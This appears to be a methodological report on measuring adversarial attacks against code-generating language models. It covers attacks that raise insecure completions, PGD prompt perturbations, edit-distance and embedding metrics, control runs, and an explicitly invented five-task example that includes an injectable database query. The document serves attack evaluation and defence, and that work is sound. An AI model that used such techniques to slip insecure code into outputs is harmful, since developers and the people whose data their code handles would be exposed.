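Across the models tested, which included CodeLlama-7B and GitHub Copilot, the share of insecure completions rose by up to 60 percentage points. Correctness fell by less than 22% in relative terms, and hardly at all for Copilot and GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. The share of insecure completions from GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct rose from 22% to 73%, but someone who tracked only its pass rate would have concluded that the attack had failed.

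Most of the comments INSEC found are hard for people to interpret and mix words and code with symbols and characters from several scripts. The models still wrote working code for ordinary tasks, probably because the rest of the prompt was intact. In tests on StarCoder-3B, five-token comments were enough for a strong attack, while 80-token comments produced fewer insecure completions and reduced correctness more.

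Security and correctness were measured on different tasks, so the results do not show how many of the insecure completions also worked. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticise the same separation in research on defences. They cite the defence SVEN, whose outputs were secure 71.91% of the time but both secure and correct only 29.14% of the time.

The most worrying programs an attack can produce are those that pass the tests and contain the flaw. Suppose that 60 of every 100 programs pass the tests before an attack and 60 pass after it, but the number of insecure programs among those that pass rises from 12 to 48. The number of working, insecure programs has quadrupled with no change in the pass rate.

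That count depends on the analyser. Tessa and colleagues describe a program generated by SVEN that unpacks data from a request header unsafely, letting an attacker run any code. CodeQL found nothing wrong with it, but another analyser, Bandit, flagged it. Jenko and colleagues reduced this risk by using CodeQL queries written for each type of flaw, and a manual check found CodeQL's verdicts 98% accurate.

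## Edit distance and embedding similarity between programs

Tests show whether the program a model generates under attack works, but not how much it differs from the one generated without the attack. Evaluators measure that difference either by counting the edits that turn one program into the other, or by using an embedding model to convert each program into a vector and comparing the vectors. Both methods need only the text of the two programs, so they also work on programs that crash or have no tests.

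### Counting edits

The *Levenshtein distance* is the smallest number of character edits that turns one text into another, before the division that gives normalised edit distance. For a text x of m characters and a text y of n characters, let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of x and the first j characters of y. Turning i characters into nothing takes i deletions, so D(i, 0) = i, and likewise D(0, j) = j. Every other value follows from three smaller ones:

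D(i, j) = min[D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1, D(i − 1, j − 1) + c]

Here c is 0 if the i-th character of x is the same as the j-th character of y, and 1 if it isn't. The three options delete a character, insert one, and match or substitute one. For `a+b` and `a-b`, the values are:

| | (nothing) | a | - | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| + | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
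| b | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The bottom right corner gives the distance, 1. Both texts have three characters, so the normalised distance is 1/3.

`return a+b` and `return a-b` have ten characters each and differ in one, so their normalised distance is 0.10, yet they give different answers whenever b isn't zero. `return sum([a,b])` has 17 characters. Getting there from `return a+b` takes eight edits: insert `sum([`, change the plus sign to a comma, and insert `])`. The distance is 8/17, or about 0.47, although the two programs agree on all numbers. (They part ways on strings, which the plus sign joins and `sum` rejects.)

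The same recurrence can run over whole symbols of the programming language, such as names, operators and brackets, instead of characters. Renaming `values` to `xs` takes five character edits per occurrence but only one symbol edit. These symbols are usually not the same as the language model's tokens, so a paper that reports a "token-level" distance should specify which kind of token it uses.

A *syntax-tree distance* compares the structure of two programs. A parser turns each program into a tree with one node for each construct, and the distance is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabelings that turns one tree into the other. The tree for `return a+b` has five nodes: the return statement, the operation below it, and the operation's parts, `a`, `+` and `b`. The tree omits comments and spacing, so the distance between a program and a reformatted copy is zero.

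The table compares four programs with `return a+b`. The tree distance is divided by the number of nodes in the larger tree.

| Program | Same result on numbers? | Characters | Symbols | Syntax tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return a-b` | No | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| `return a+` | Does not parse | 0.10 | 0.25 | No tree |
| `return not x` | No | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| `return sum([a,b])` | Yes | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

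The only program that does the same job has the largest character-level edit distance, larger even than an unrelated program's. Edit distances computed on symbols or syntax trees correctly place the unrelated program furthest away, but they still place the program with the wrong operator much closer than the equivalent one.

The same thing happens with `count_in_range`, where the program with strict inequalities differs from the clean one by two characters out of 44, a distance of 0.05. The program that returned the list of matching numbers becomes a correct count if someone wraps the list in `len()`, which adds five characters for a total of 51, a distance of 0.10. No cut-off on edit distance will separate right programs from wrong ones when an error can be a smaller edit than a correct rewrite.

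Normalised edit distance is also high whenever one program is much longer than the other. Turning a text into a longer one takes at least as many insertions as the difference in length, so the distance can never fall below 1 minus the ratio of the shorter length to the longer. If the clean program has 100 characters and the attacked output has 1,000, the distance is at least 0.90 whatever the extra text contains. The longer output could be mostly repetition, or it could be a correct function followed by a long usage example. Comparing only the function bodies, as Tai did, removes some of this effect. Tai's attack produced a mean distance of 0.73, which is compatible with either collapse or a different solution to the same task.

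An evaluator who suspects that a model's output has collapsed may be unable to measure it with a tree distance, because the output may not parse. Python's own parser returns no tree for `return low) values values values (`. Other parsers recover a partial tree, but the distance then depends on how they handle errors. If the evaluator leaves such programs out, the average covers only the outputs that still parse, and the attack looks milder than it was.

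### How far programs drift when prompts vary

*Code Roulette* (Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues, 2025) measures how much programs change when the wording of a request changes. It uses TSED, a syntax-tree similarity score on which 1 means identical and 0 means completely different.

They used 62 tasks: 20 old problems from LeetCode (a site for practising programming), 20 that LeetCode published in March 2025, and 22 open-ended tasks they wrote themselves. For each task, they asked a model for five programs from the original prompt, then altered a growing share of the prompt and asked for five more at each level. The score at a level is the average similarity over all pairs of one program from the original prompt and one from the altered prompt. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, all since superseded.

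Typos reduced similarity the most. As the share of mistyped characters rose from zero to 60%, similarity fell quickly to about 0.3 in all four models and then levelled off. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms caused a sharp drop, but replacing more had little further effect. Even with heavy replacement, similarity ended just below 0.5 for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini and never fell below 0.6 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Paraphrases had much the same effect as synonyms.

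By the time the similarity scores levelled off at about 0.3, typos had made the requests unreadable. The models still wrote code because Paleyes and colleagues had put fixed text around each request identifying it as a coding task, and the typos did not affect that text. The resulting code still scored about 0.3 against code written for the real request, probably in large part because most Python programs contain function definitions, assignments and return statements. A score of 0.3 on this scale may therefore mean that two programs have nothing in common except the language.

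The top of the scale also needs checking, because even at temperature 0 the models did not always give the same output for the same prompt. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about 0.9 when a prompt was repeated, and the other two models were less consistent. On the open-ended tasks, programs generated from the same unaltered prompt had an average similarity of 0.7. A score of 0.65 after an attack on those tasks would therefore indicate almost no change, but the same score would indicate a large change for a model that reliably gives the same output.

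Programs also change less when the task is familiar to the model. Similarity fell below 0.5 after changes to 10% of the prompt on the open-ended tasks, but only after changes to more than half of it on the new LeetCode problems. The old LeetCode problems were more stable still. Paleyes and colleagues attribute this to training data, since a model that has already seen a problem can recognise it from very little of the prompt. HumanEval is older than all four models, so a small drift on it may have the same cause.

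These similarity scores do not measure whether the code got worse. Paleyes and colleagues deliberately did not test whether the programs worked, and they note that code with a different structure may give identical results, while code with a similar structure may not. If similarity falls from 0.9 to 0.6 under synonym substitution, all the programs could still be correct but written differently.

### Turning a program into one vector

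*Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity divides the sum of the products of two vectors' matching coordinates by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and vectors that point in opposite directions score −1. Doubling the length of a vector doesn't change the score.

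To compare programs by embedding similarity, an evaluator must convert each program, whatever its length, into a single vector. These vectors come from a model's later layers, so they differ from the token embeddings that PGD perturbs.

A language model such as CodeLlama computes a vector for every token at each layer. Each vector depends on its own token and all the tokens before it, so only the last token's vector depends on the whole program. Tai runs a function body through the model by itself and uses the final layer's vector for the last token to represent the program. But CodeLlama was trained to predict the next token, so this vector also reflects what is likely to follow the program, and the way a function ends may affect it more than an error in the middle.

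Averaging the vectors of all the tokens avoids that dependence on the ending, but small changes then have less effect in longer programs. Suppose a program has 20 tokens whose vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If one token is replaced by a new one whose vector also has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, the cosine between the old and new averages is 19/20, or 0.95. The two changed operators in `count_in_range` would give 0.90 in a program of this length and 0.99 in one with 200 tokens. Real vectors depend on their neighbours, so changing one token also shifts the vectors of others, but a small change still has less effect in a longer program.

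The evaluator can also use a separate model for encoding code. Duan and colleagues average the token vectors from such an encoder, rank rewritten blocks of code by their cosine similarity to the original, and keep the most similar ones. They do not treat a high cosine as proof that two programs behave the same way.

Tai chose between some of these options in a trial with 20 tasks, which compared the last token's vector, the average and a simple count of token sequences. Tai checked whether estimates of shared information between programs stayed below the estimates for their prompts, as theory requires. Estimates from the last token exceeded this limit for one of five classes of edit, and those from the average did so for four. This check is a reasonable way to choose a vector for estimating information, but it doesn't test whether cosine similarity can distinguish a working program from a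 broken one.

### Why a raw cosine needs a baseline

Two unrelated texts can have a high cosine similarity if all the vectors a model produces share a large common part. For example, the cosine of (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) is 100/101, or about 0.99. Without the shared part, (10, 0, 0), the vectors become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their cosine is 0. The 10 might represent a property of every input, such as being written in Python.

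Paleyes and colleagues found that BERTScore, which compares two texts through the cosines of their token vectors, produced scores in a narrow range. Their 26,532 comparisons averaged 0.98 and all scored above 0.91, even though the study included unreadable prompts. A score of 0.95, which might suggest that two texts are nearly identical, was therefore well below average. They used TSED instead because its scores spread over most of the range from 0 to 1.

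Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2023), in *CodeBERTScore*, measured the problem directly for their own version of BERTScore. Random pairs of unrelated programs had an average score of 0.78 in Java and 0.76 in C++. They suggest rescaling a score s with the average b for unrelated pairs:

s′ = (s − b) / (1 − b)

Rescaling turns a Java score of 0.89 into 0.50 and a score of 0.78 into 0. It makes scores easier to read but does not change how they rank programs.

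An evaluator needs to know how widely the scores of unrelated pairs vary, as well as their average, because many unrelated pairs will score above the average. The evaluator can measure this with programs from any attack experiment by pairing each clean program with the clean program for a different task and computing all the cosines with the same model and method. If 30% of the mismatched pairs score higher than an attacked program does against its own clean version, the cosine is poor evidence that the attacked program still has anything to do with the task.

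Tai reports a median cosine of 0.46 between clean and attacked programs, but gives no baseline for unrelated functions. The median is low for CodeLlama. When Tai added the same security comment to every prompt, the programs before and after had a median cosine of 0.973 and a mean of 0.883, which suggests that most hardly changed and a minority changed a lot. But the attacked programs had lost nearly all resemblance to the clean ones if unrelated functions average about 0.4 in these vectors, and kept a good deal of it if the average is 0.1.

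### With or without the prompt

The embeddings so far are computed from the program alone. Tai calls these *output-only* embeddings. A *context-mixed* embedding is computed by running the prompt followed by the program through the model and taking the vector at the last token, so it also depends on what the program was supposed to do.

Tai tested whether either kind tracks correctness, without involving any attack. For each task, Tai compared the model's program with the reference solution, which is known to be correct, and then checked whether programs with a higher cosine were more likely to pass the tests. The results are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. A value of 1 would mean the two rankings agree as closely as possible, and 0 would mean they are unrelated.

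Correlations with a pass/fail result are hard to picture, because so many tasks tie. They convert into something plainer. If q is the pass rate and ρ the correlation, a randomly chosen passing program has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen failing one with probability

½ [1 + ρ / √(3q(1 − q))]

A coin toss would give 50%. The table shows this probability after each correlation, using Tai's pass rates of 36.0%, 83.5% and 47.6%.

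| Model and tasks (164 each) | Context-mixed | Output-only |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, HumanEval | 0.358 (72%) | −0.096 (44%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, HumanEval | 0.221 (67%) | 0.211 (66%) |
| CodeLlama-7B, MBPP | 0.225 (63%) | −0.044 (47%) |

With the prompt included, cosine similarity has a weak but statistically significant correlation with correctness in all three cases, though Tai labels these tests exploratory and does not correct for multiple comparisons. Without the prompt, the correlation disappears for CodeLlama on both sets of tasks.

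Tai's main text describes the output-only cosine as having essentially no correlation with passing. This is true of CodeLlama but not of Qwen, where the output-only correlation is nearly as high as the context-mixed one and also significant (p = 0.007). Adding the prompt therefore strengthened the correlation for CodeLlama but made almost no difference for Qwen.

Context-mixed cosine similarity is the better signal, but it would still be a poor test of whether a program passes. On HumanEval, Qwen's passing programs had a mean similarity of 0.846 (standard deviation 0.084), and its failing programs had a mean of 0.774 (standard deviation 0.134). The two groups overlap so much that any threshold would misclassify many programs.

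Tai's explanation is that removing the prompt also removes the information about which problem the program is meant to solve, leaving only a comparison of strings. But each correlation is computed across different tasks, so any property of a task that raises both the cosine and the chance of passing would also produce it. For example, easy tasks tend to have short solutions, and two short programs after a long prompt may have similar vectors because most of the input is the same. The model is also more likely to solve an easy task. Comparing several programs for the same task, some right and some wrong, would rule this out.

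Anyone who uses context-mixed vectors to study an attack also has to choose which prompt to put before the attacked program. With the altered prompt, the cosine drops even if the program stays the same. Putting the clean prompt before both programs limits the comparison to the programs. It also raises the baseline, because the two inputs then share a long stretch of text, so the programs in each mismatched pair also need a shared clean prompt before them.

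### CodeBERTScore

Compressing a program into one vector loses detail, and CodeBERTScore avoids this by comparing tokens. Zhou and colleagues started with CodeBERT, an encoder for code and text, and trained it further on each of five programming languages. The score takes these steps:

1. Run the task description and the reference solution through the encoder together, and do the same with the description and the generated program.
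2. Discard the vectors of the description. Its only role is to influence the vectors of the code.
3. Discard brackets, dots, commas and other punctuation, but keep arithmetic operators.
4. Compute the cosine between every remaining token of one program and every remaining token of the other.
5. Average the best match for each generated token (the precision, P) and the best match for each reference token (the recall, R).
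6. Combine the two averages, either with equal weight or as 10PR/(9P + R), which favours recall.

Weighting recall above precision should help penalise repetitive output. An output that is just the word `values` repeated would have high precision, because each copy matches the `values` in the reference, but low recall, because the rest of the reference has no good match.

Step 3 may hide the kind of error an evaluator is looking for. Zhou and colleagues list arithmetic operators as the only exception. Read literally, the rule discards `<` and `<=`, so the boundary error in `count_in_range` could affect the score only through the vectors of the surrounding tokens.

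In the CodeBERTScore paper's main example, the reference is a Java function that finds the position of an item in a list. One candidate returns only whether the item is present, and another returns the position but uses a different loop. BLEU, a measure of shared token sequences borrowed from machine translation, scores the incorrect first candidate higher, while CodeBERTScore scores the correct second one higher.

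For a broader test, Zhou and colleagues took programs that the model Codex had written for HumanEval tasks in four languages, along with their test results. Their main statistic, Kendall's τ, uses pairs of programs for the same problem, so differences between tasks can't inflate it as they might in Tai's experiment. It is the share of pairs in which the score and the tests agree about which program is better, minus the share in which they disagree. The share that agrees is therefore (1 + τ)/2:

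| Score | Java | C++ | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERTScore | 78% | 66% | 71% | 66% |
| METEOR | 78% | 65% | 71% | 66% |
| chrF | 77% | 66% | 70% | 65% |
| BLEU | 74% | 56% | 70% | 62% |

METEOR matches words and, like BLEU, comes from machine translation. METEOR and the character-based chrF predict whether a program works about as well as CodeBERTScore does in every language, so CodeBERTScore's vectors add very little to a comparison of the text for this task. CodeBERTScore has a clearer lead in matching the preferences of human programmers. All four scores rank the wrong program higher in at least a fifth of the pairs.

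These scores also benefited from a correct reference. Attack experiments usually compare the model's output with the program it generated before the attack, which may itself be wrong. Similarity to that earlier program is a good sign only on tasks where that program was correct.

Another example from Zhou and colleagues shows that token vectors can match commands that are on the same subject but behave differently. Given the reference `shutil.rmtree(folder)`, chrF ranks the fragment `(folder)` above `os.rmdir(f)` because the fragment shares more characters with the reference. CodeBERTScore does better by ranking the fragment last. It ranks `os.rmdir(folder)` first, which Zhou and colleagues treat as another way to delete a folder. But `os.rmdir` works only on an empty folder, whereas `shutil.rmtree` deletes the folder and everything in it. If the folder isn't empty, swapping one command for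 the other would cause either an error or a serious loss of files.

### Do newer code embeddings track behaviour?

Encoders, the models that turn code into vectors, have improved since CodeBERT. In *Lost in the Latent Space*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 14 recent encoders and asked whether one vector can capture both what a program does and how someone wrote it.

They trained small classifiers on the vectors to predict either a program's algorithm type or its author. They also checked whether programs lie closer to those with the same problem tags in different languages or to those by the same author. They then made edits that preserve a program's behaviour, such as changing how it initialises variables, and measured how far each edit moved the vector.

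Models that retained more information about style and structure tended to generalise worse across programs with the same purpose. Models with similar retrieval performance could still react very differently to the same edit. Sun and colleagues conclude that no single representation of code yet serves every use.

The same cosine similarity can mean different things for different encoders. One encoder might give nearly identical embeddings to a program written with a comprehension and the same program written with a loop, while another places them far apart. Before using an encoder to judge attacks, it would be sensible to measure how low the cosine similarity falls between programs that pass the same tests.

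The study also uses a fairly coarse proxy for function. An algorithm tag such as "dynamic programming" or "greedy" describes only the general approach, which a solution with an off-by-one error shares with the correct version. All the edits in the final experiment preserve behaviour, so it measures how much a vector moves when it ideally should not. It does not test whether a vector moves after a one-character change that breaks the program. An evaluator needs that sensitivity to detect a subtle adversarial variant, but averaging is likely to make it low.

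### What the measures add to a pass rate

Edit distance and cosine similarity can show that a program changed but not whether it became worse, because both are symmetric. Swapping the clean and attacked programs leaves the score unchanged, so an edit that repairs a broken program scores the same as the reverse edit, which breaks a working one. This matters in practice because the random edits in ReCode led one model to solve about as many new tasks as it stopped solving. An average distance over those tasks would count the repairs together with the damage.

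Edit distance is most useful when it is small. If a task goes from passing to failing and the distance between the two programs is 0.05, the evaluator can find the changed characters in seconds and see what went wrong. A program degraded throughout would normally have a higher distance, but one with a single missing bracket would not. If the distance is exactly 0, the attack did not change the program, and a different test result points to a fault in the testing, such as a time limit that the program only just meets.

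A large edit distance has more possible explanations, and cosine similarity can help narrow them down if there is a baseline to compare it with. If an attacked program has an edit distance of 0.7 but a cosine similarity far above that of mismatched pairs, it is probably still on the same subject and may be a correct solution in another style. If the similarity is no higher than for mismatched pairs, the program could be a sound answer to a different request or no answer at all, and the evaluator has to read it to find out.

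## A procedure for telling adversarial variants from collapse

An evaluator can usually tell adversarial variants from collapse by taking several measurements in the right order, but no single measurement is enough. The evaluator should read the prompt first, because it is often impossible to tell from the program alone whether the task has changed. Whoever reads the prompts should not see the outputs, because seeing garbled code can bias them toward calling the prompt garbled too.

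The evaluator starts with tasks that the model normally solves, and solves securely, from the clean prompt. Duan and colleagues follow a similar rule when they attack models that summarise code, leaving out any sample whose clean summary already scores zero. The steps are then:

1. Compare the altered prompt with the original, token by token, and set aside any task where the two are identical.
2. Convert the altered prompt to text, tokenize it again, and run the model on the result. If only the raw vectors do damage, report that separately as an embedding-space result.
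3. Have someone read the altered prompt and record whether it asks for the same program, a different program, or nothing a person can make out.
4. Check that the output parses, defines the function that the tests call, and doesn't just repeat itself.
5. Run the functional tests and the security tests.
6. Measure the edit distance and embedding similarity between the attacked and clean programs, and compare both with baselines.

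Step 1 is necessary because an edit can leave the prompt unchanged. Each of Tai's synonym edits swaps one verb for another, such as "Check" for "Verify", so it has no effect on a docstring without that verb. In one run on 50 tasks, the program's embedding was identical before and after the synonym edit for 48 of them. Tai does not give the cause. CodeLlama may have been very robust to 48 real changes, or most of the prompts may never have changed, in which case the run barely tested its robustness.

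The security tests in step 5 can fail for technical reasons unrelated to security. Tai tried SecurityEval, a set of 121 tasks labelled by type of flaw, but the code that extracts function bodies failed because SecurityEval does not consistently name the function to extract and many of its solutions are whole files. Running the extraction and the tests on the reference solutions first would expose such problems.

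Some papers already report checks on their altered inputs alongside the attack's success rate. *AdvCodeGen* (Jung, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewrote C and C++ functions to hide flaws from vulnerability detectors, and discarded any rewrite in which a parser found an error. Its best success rate was 81.5%. It also reports that 97.19% of rewrites compiled and 91.88% passed unit tests, so about 8% may have changed what the code does. For code generation, the equivalent check is to measure the share of altered prompts that still describe the same program.

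### Which measurement decides

| Outcome | Altered prompt | Output | Tests | Distance from clean program | Deciding measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Same request | Same program, or one that clean reruns also produce | Same results | Within the range of clean reruns | Comparison with clean reruns |
| Harmless rewrite | Same request | Different program | Passes all | Any | Functional and security tests |
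| Wrong variant | Same request | Coherent program | Fails functional tests | Any, sometimes tiny | Reading the prompt |
| Insecure but passing variant | Same request | Coherent program | Passes functional tests, fails security tests | Any | Security tests |
| Changed task | Different request, or none that a person can read | Coherent program | Fails functional tests | Any | Reading the prompt |
| Collapse | Any | No serious attempt | Fails functional tests | Usually large | Parse and repetition checks, then reading the output |

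Both kinds of variant in the table are adversarial variants. A coherent program written from an unreadable prompt is hard to classify. This procedure groups it with the changed tasks, because the prompt contained no readable request for the model to misunderstand, but an evaluator should report how many such cases there are.

Pass rate, edit distance and similarity, even used together, cannot distinguish a wrong variant from a changed task, because both fail the tests and both can be close to the clean program or far from it. They also cannot distinguish a harmless rewrite from an insecure variant that passes the tests, which only a security test can do. When a changed task produces a program that has nothing in common with the original, only reading the output can distinguish it from collapse.

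Inferring a changed task from the program without reading the prompt is risky, because models often solve the wrong problem even without an attack. *IndustryCode* (2026), a benchmark of industrial programming tasks, attributes 30.2% of failures to misunderstanding the question. *TGPR* (2025), a paper on models that debug their own code, has a separate error category for programs that address a "tangentially related problem". If the altered prompt is still clear, a program that solves the wrong problem is evidence of an adversarial variant.

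Some published success criteria don't distinguish between these outcomes. Duan and colleagues count an attack on a summariser as successful when the summary shares no four-word sequence with the reference. A fluent description of the wrong function and gibberish can both meet that criterion.

### Parse and repetition checks

Even without an attack, the share of failures that are syntax errors varies widely between models and languages. In *ClassEval-Pro* (2026), where models write whole classes, syntax errors made up 0.6% of 500 annotated failures. In *IndustryCode*, which includes specialised industrial languages, they made up 32.8%. In *CangjieBench* (2026), about 83% of the failed programs that models wrote directly in Cangjie, a language with little training data, had syntax borrowed from Python, Rust, Java or Swift. A Cangjie program that uses Python's `if x > 0:` won't compile, but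 it is clearly a serious attempt at the task.

Code after the function can also make an output unparseable. One example in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* ends with a `print` call that tries out the function but has too many closing brackets, so Python rejects the whole file. An evaluator can avoid this by finding the first complete definition of the requested function and parsing and testing only that. The same rule has to apply to the clean outputs, or the comparison will favor the attacked programs.

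An output that stops at the length limit may also fail to parse, although its code may be good up to that point. *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (2025) lists incomplete code separately from syntax violations, and rerunning the prompt with a higher limit will often show which of the two occurred. Models that reason before answering may never produce any code. *Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy* (2026) found that endless thinking loops caused 20% of the errors made by Qwen3-4B and 23% of those made by Qwen3-Coder-Next, again with no attack.

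For repetition, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Code Copycat Conundrum*, split the code into words, ignore punctuation, and compute

rep-n = 100 × (1 − distinct n-word sequences / all n-word sequences)

If the output is `return low)` followed by the word `values` 50 times, it has 52 words and 50 three-word sequences. Only three of those sequences are distinct, so rep-3 is 94. The shorter output `return low) values values values (` contains no repeated three-word sequence, so it scores 0 and passes the repetition check, but the parser rejects it. A file that defines the same valid function twenty times may parse, but the repetition check flags it.

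A model with a high repetition score may still have made a serious attempt, because the repetition may begin after a correct answer. Liu and colleagues built a tool that keeps the first copy of a repeated passage and deletes the others, which raised the pass@1 of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B-Instruct from 18.5% to 40.4%. If an attack only makes a model keep generating text after a correct function, the function should pass, and the evaluator can report the repeated text separately.

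### Control runs

Each control replaces one part of the attack with something simpler. All of them need the same tasks, model weights and decoding settings as the attack.

*Random noise* tests whether the gradient mattered. The evaluator takes PGD's final perturbation, keeps the size of the change in every coordinate, and chooses each sign at random. If the attack rounds its vectors to tokens, the evaluator must round the noisy vectors too. If noise does as much damage as PGD, the signs chosen using the gradient were no more damaging than random ones. Even if PGD does much more damage, it may not have found adversarial variants, because following the gradient can also cause collapse efficiently.

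*Random token replacement* tests whether the attack's choice of tokens matters. If PGD changed 40 tokens in a prompt, the control puts random valid tokens in the same 40 positions. If both do equal damage, losing the original words would explain the result. If PGD's tokens do more harm, the next step is to read them, since they may be under-trained tokens or words that happen to describe another task.

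*Harmless paraphrases* show how much damage any rewording does. Jung and colleagues included a similar baseline, in which a language model rewrote each function without being told to fool the detector. They report success rates 15–30% higher for their full method. The plain rewrites must therefore have fooled the detectors fairly often, and an evaluator who reported only the full method's rate would have attributed all of its success to the attack.

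*Repeated sampling of the clean prompt* shows how much the output varies without an attack. It has to be done for each task, because an average over tasks can mislead. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, the base model never wrote an unparseable answer to 363 of 421 prompts, and the worst tenth of the prompts accounted for 92.6% of its invalid answers. One of the further-trained models wrote at least one invalid answer to all but 29 prompts. A parse failure under attack would therefore be informative on most of the base model's tasks but on very few of the other model's.

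*Unrelated program pairs* give a baseline for similarity. Tai used this control for one measure, an estimate of how much information the clean and attacked programs share (their mutual information). For one set of mild edits to CodeLlama's prompts, a neural-network estimator gave 11.85 nats for the real pairs and 2.93 for shuffled pairs, which should share almost no information. A nearest-neighbour estimator gave 3.62 and 0.02. Without the shuffled pairs, a reader might have taken a score of 2.93 nats from the first estimator as evidence of shared information.

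*A sweep over ε* shows how the outcomes change as the attack gets stronger. If coherent wrong programs appear at intermediate values and most outputs collapse at higher ones, the attack can find adversarial variants but is too strong at high ε. If the output goes straight from correct to collapsed, the sweep gives no evidence that the attack finds variants at any strength. An evaluator who picks the value of ε with the most variants should confirm the result on new tasks, since some value will look best by chance.

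Tai's account of the PGD run on CodeLlama includes no noise control, no random-token control and no sweep.

### Thresholds from baselines

A fixed cut-off is easy to state and copy, but how much clean output it flags depends on the model and the programming language. Liu and colleagues measured an average rep-3 of 30.7 for CodeLlama-7B-Instruct on ordinary HumanEval prompts, compared with 7.3 for WizardCoder-15B and 3.8 for the human-written reference solutions. A limit of 20 is far above the reference average, yet it would classify CodeLlama's average clean output as collapsed. On the Java version of HumanEval, the same model averaged 11.0, well under that limit.

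*CREME* (2025), a method for making code models more robust, keeps only altered prompts with a robustness drop of at least 0.3, because randomness in generation can cause smaller drops. The reason is sound, but one threshold can't suit every task. Suppose an evaluator draws ten programs from each of two identical prompts and compares the pass rates. If the model solves the task half the time, the second rate will be at least 0.3 lower than the first about 13% of the time. If it solves the task 95% of the time, this will happen in less than 1% of comparisons.

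Clean reruns give a threshold with a known error rate. The evaluator scores m programs from the clean prompt, for instance by their distance from a reference clean program, and counts the k that score at least as high as the attacked program. Then

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

If the attack had no effect, the attacked program would be like one more clean rerun and equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 19 reruns, an attacked program that scores higher than all of them has p = 1/20, or 0.05. Over 164 tasks, an attack that does nothing would still produce about eight such results, so a handful of unusual programs is not evidence of an effect. (The evaluator has to sample the attacked program and the reruns at the same temperature, above 0.)

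When no baseline can settle the question, an evaluator can still test several thresholds and publish the results, so readers can see which verdicts depend on the choice. Tai accepts a defensive prompt filter only if, among other conditions, it lowers estimated prompt leakage by at least 25%, and calls this number a policy choice. Removing the examples from CodeLlama's prompts met the leakage requirement when Tai set it at 5%, but failed at 10%.

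### Five attacked tasks

The following results are invented. The model solves all five tasks securely from the clean prompts. The attack changes every prompt and delivers the changed version as text.

The prompt for `count_in_range` still specifies a count that includes both ends, but the program uses strict inequalities. The request for `find_user`, which looks up a name in a database, is also intact. The clean program passes the name to the database as a separate value, while the attacked program pastes it into the query, so a name containing database commands could expose other people's records.

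For `longest_word`, the attack changes "longest" to "last", and the model returns the last word in the list. The only example in the docstring fits both versions, because its longest word also comes last. For `reverse_lines`, the attack makes the docstring unreadable, and the output is `return text)` followed by the word `text` 50 times. For `is_even`, the attack rewords the task as checking whether a number is divisible by two. The model writes a correct function in a different way, then adds a `print` call with an extra bracket.

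| Task | Same request? | Complete function? | Tests on the function | Edit distance | Unrelated pairs with a higher cosine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `count_in_range` | Yes | Yes | Fails functional | 0.05 | 0% | Wrong variant |
| `find_user` | Yes | Yes | Passes functional, fails security | 0.20 | 0% | Insecure but passing variant |
| `longest_word` | No | Yes | Fails functional | 0.54 | 20% | Changed task |
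| `reverse_lines` | Unreadable | No | Fails functional | 0.88 | 55% | Collapse |
| `is_even` | Yes | Yes | Passes all | 0.35 | 1% | Harmless rewrite |

An evaluator who ran the functional tests on the raw outputs would count four failures and report an attack success rate of 80%. That figure would include `is_even`, which works except for the extra bracket that stops Python from loading it, and would leave out the insecure function.

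The procedure gives these rates instead:

- adversarial variants: 2 of 5 (40%), one wrong and one insecure
- changed tasks: 1 of 5 (20%)
- collapse: 1 of 5 (20%)

The remaining task is a harmless rewrite. With so few tasks, the rates are very uncertain, and the 95% Wilson interval for the variant rate runs from 12% to 77%.

The controls could change how the evaluator explains these rates. If random token replacement also makes `reverse_lines` collapse but leaves the other four programs unharmed, the evaluator can explain the collapse without the gradient. The two variants would still be evidence that the attack found something specific.

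### Collapse as an availability failure

Collapse belongs in the results as an availability failure, with its own rate. A developer who asks for a function and gets `text text text` has been denied the service, whatever the evaluator calls the output, so leaving collapse out would understate the attack's effect.

For collapse, the evaluator should instead report how often a request produces no usable program, whether a retry fixes it, and how much computation the bad output uses. Of 10,399 repetitive snippets Liu and colleagues collected, 89.9% ran past the token limit. If a normal answer takes 60 tokens, one that runs to a 512-token limit takes more than eight times as many. An attack that reliably caused this could also slow the service for other users.

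The size of the attacker's change also matters more here. A short comment that made the model generate up to its output limit on every request would be a real vulnerability, whereas replacing a whole docstring with gibberish achieves little more than deleting it would.

The remedies differ as well. A service can catch most collapsed outputs with a parser, a repetition check and a retry, but none of these would stop the boundary error in `count_in_range`. The service should judge a remedy for collapse by how many usable programs it delivers, because a remedy can reduce the symptom and still make the service worse. Liu and colleagues tried a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written. On DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B-Instruct, it cut their combined repetition score from 29.1 to 0.5, but pass@1 fell from 18.5% to 0.2%.
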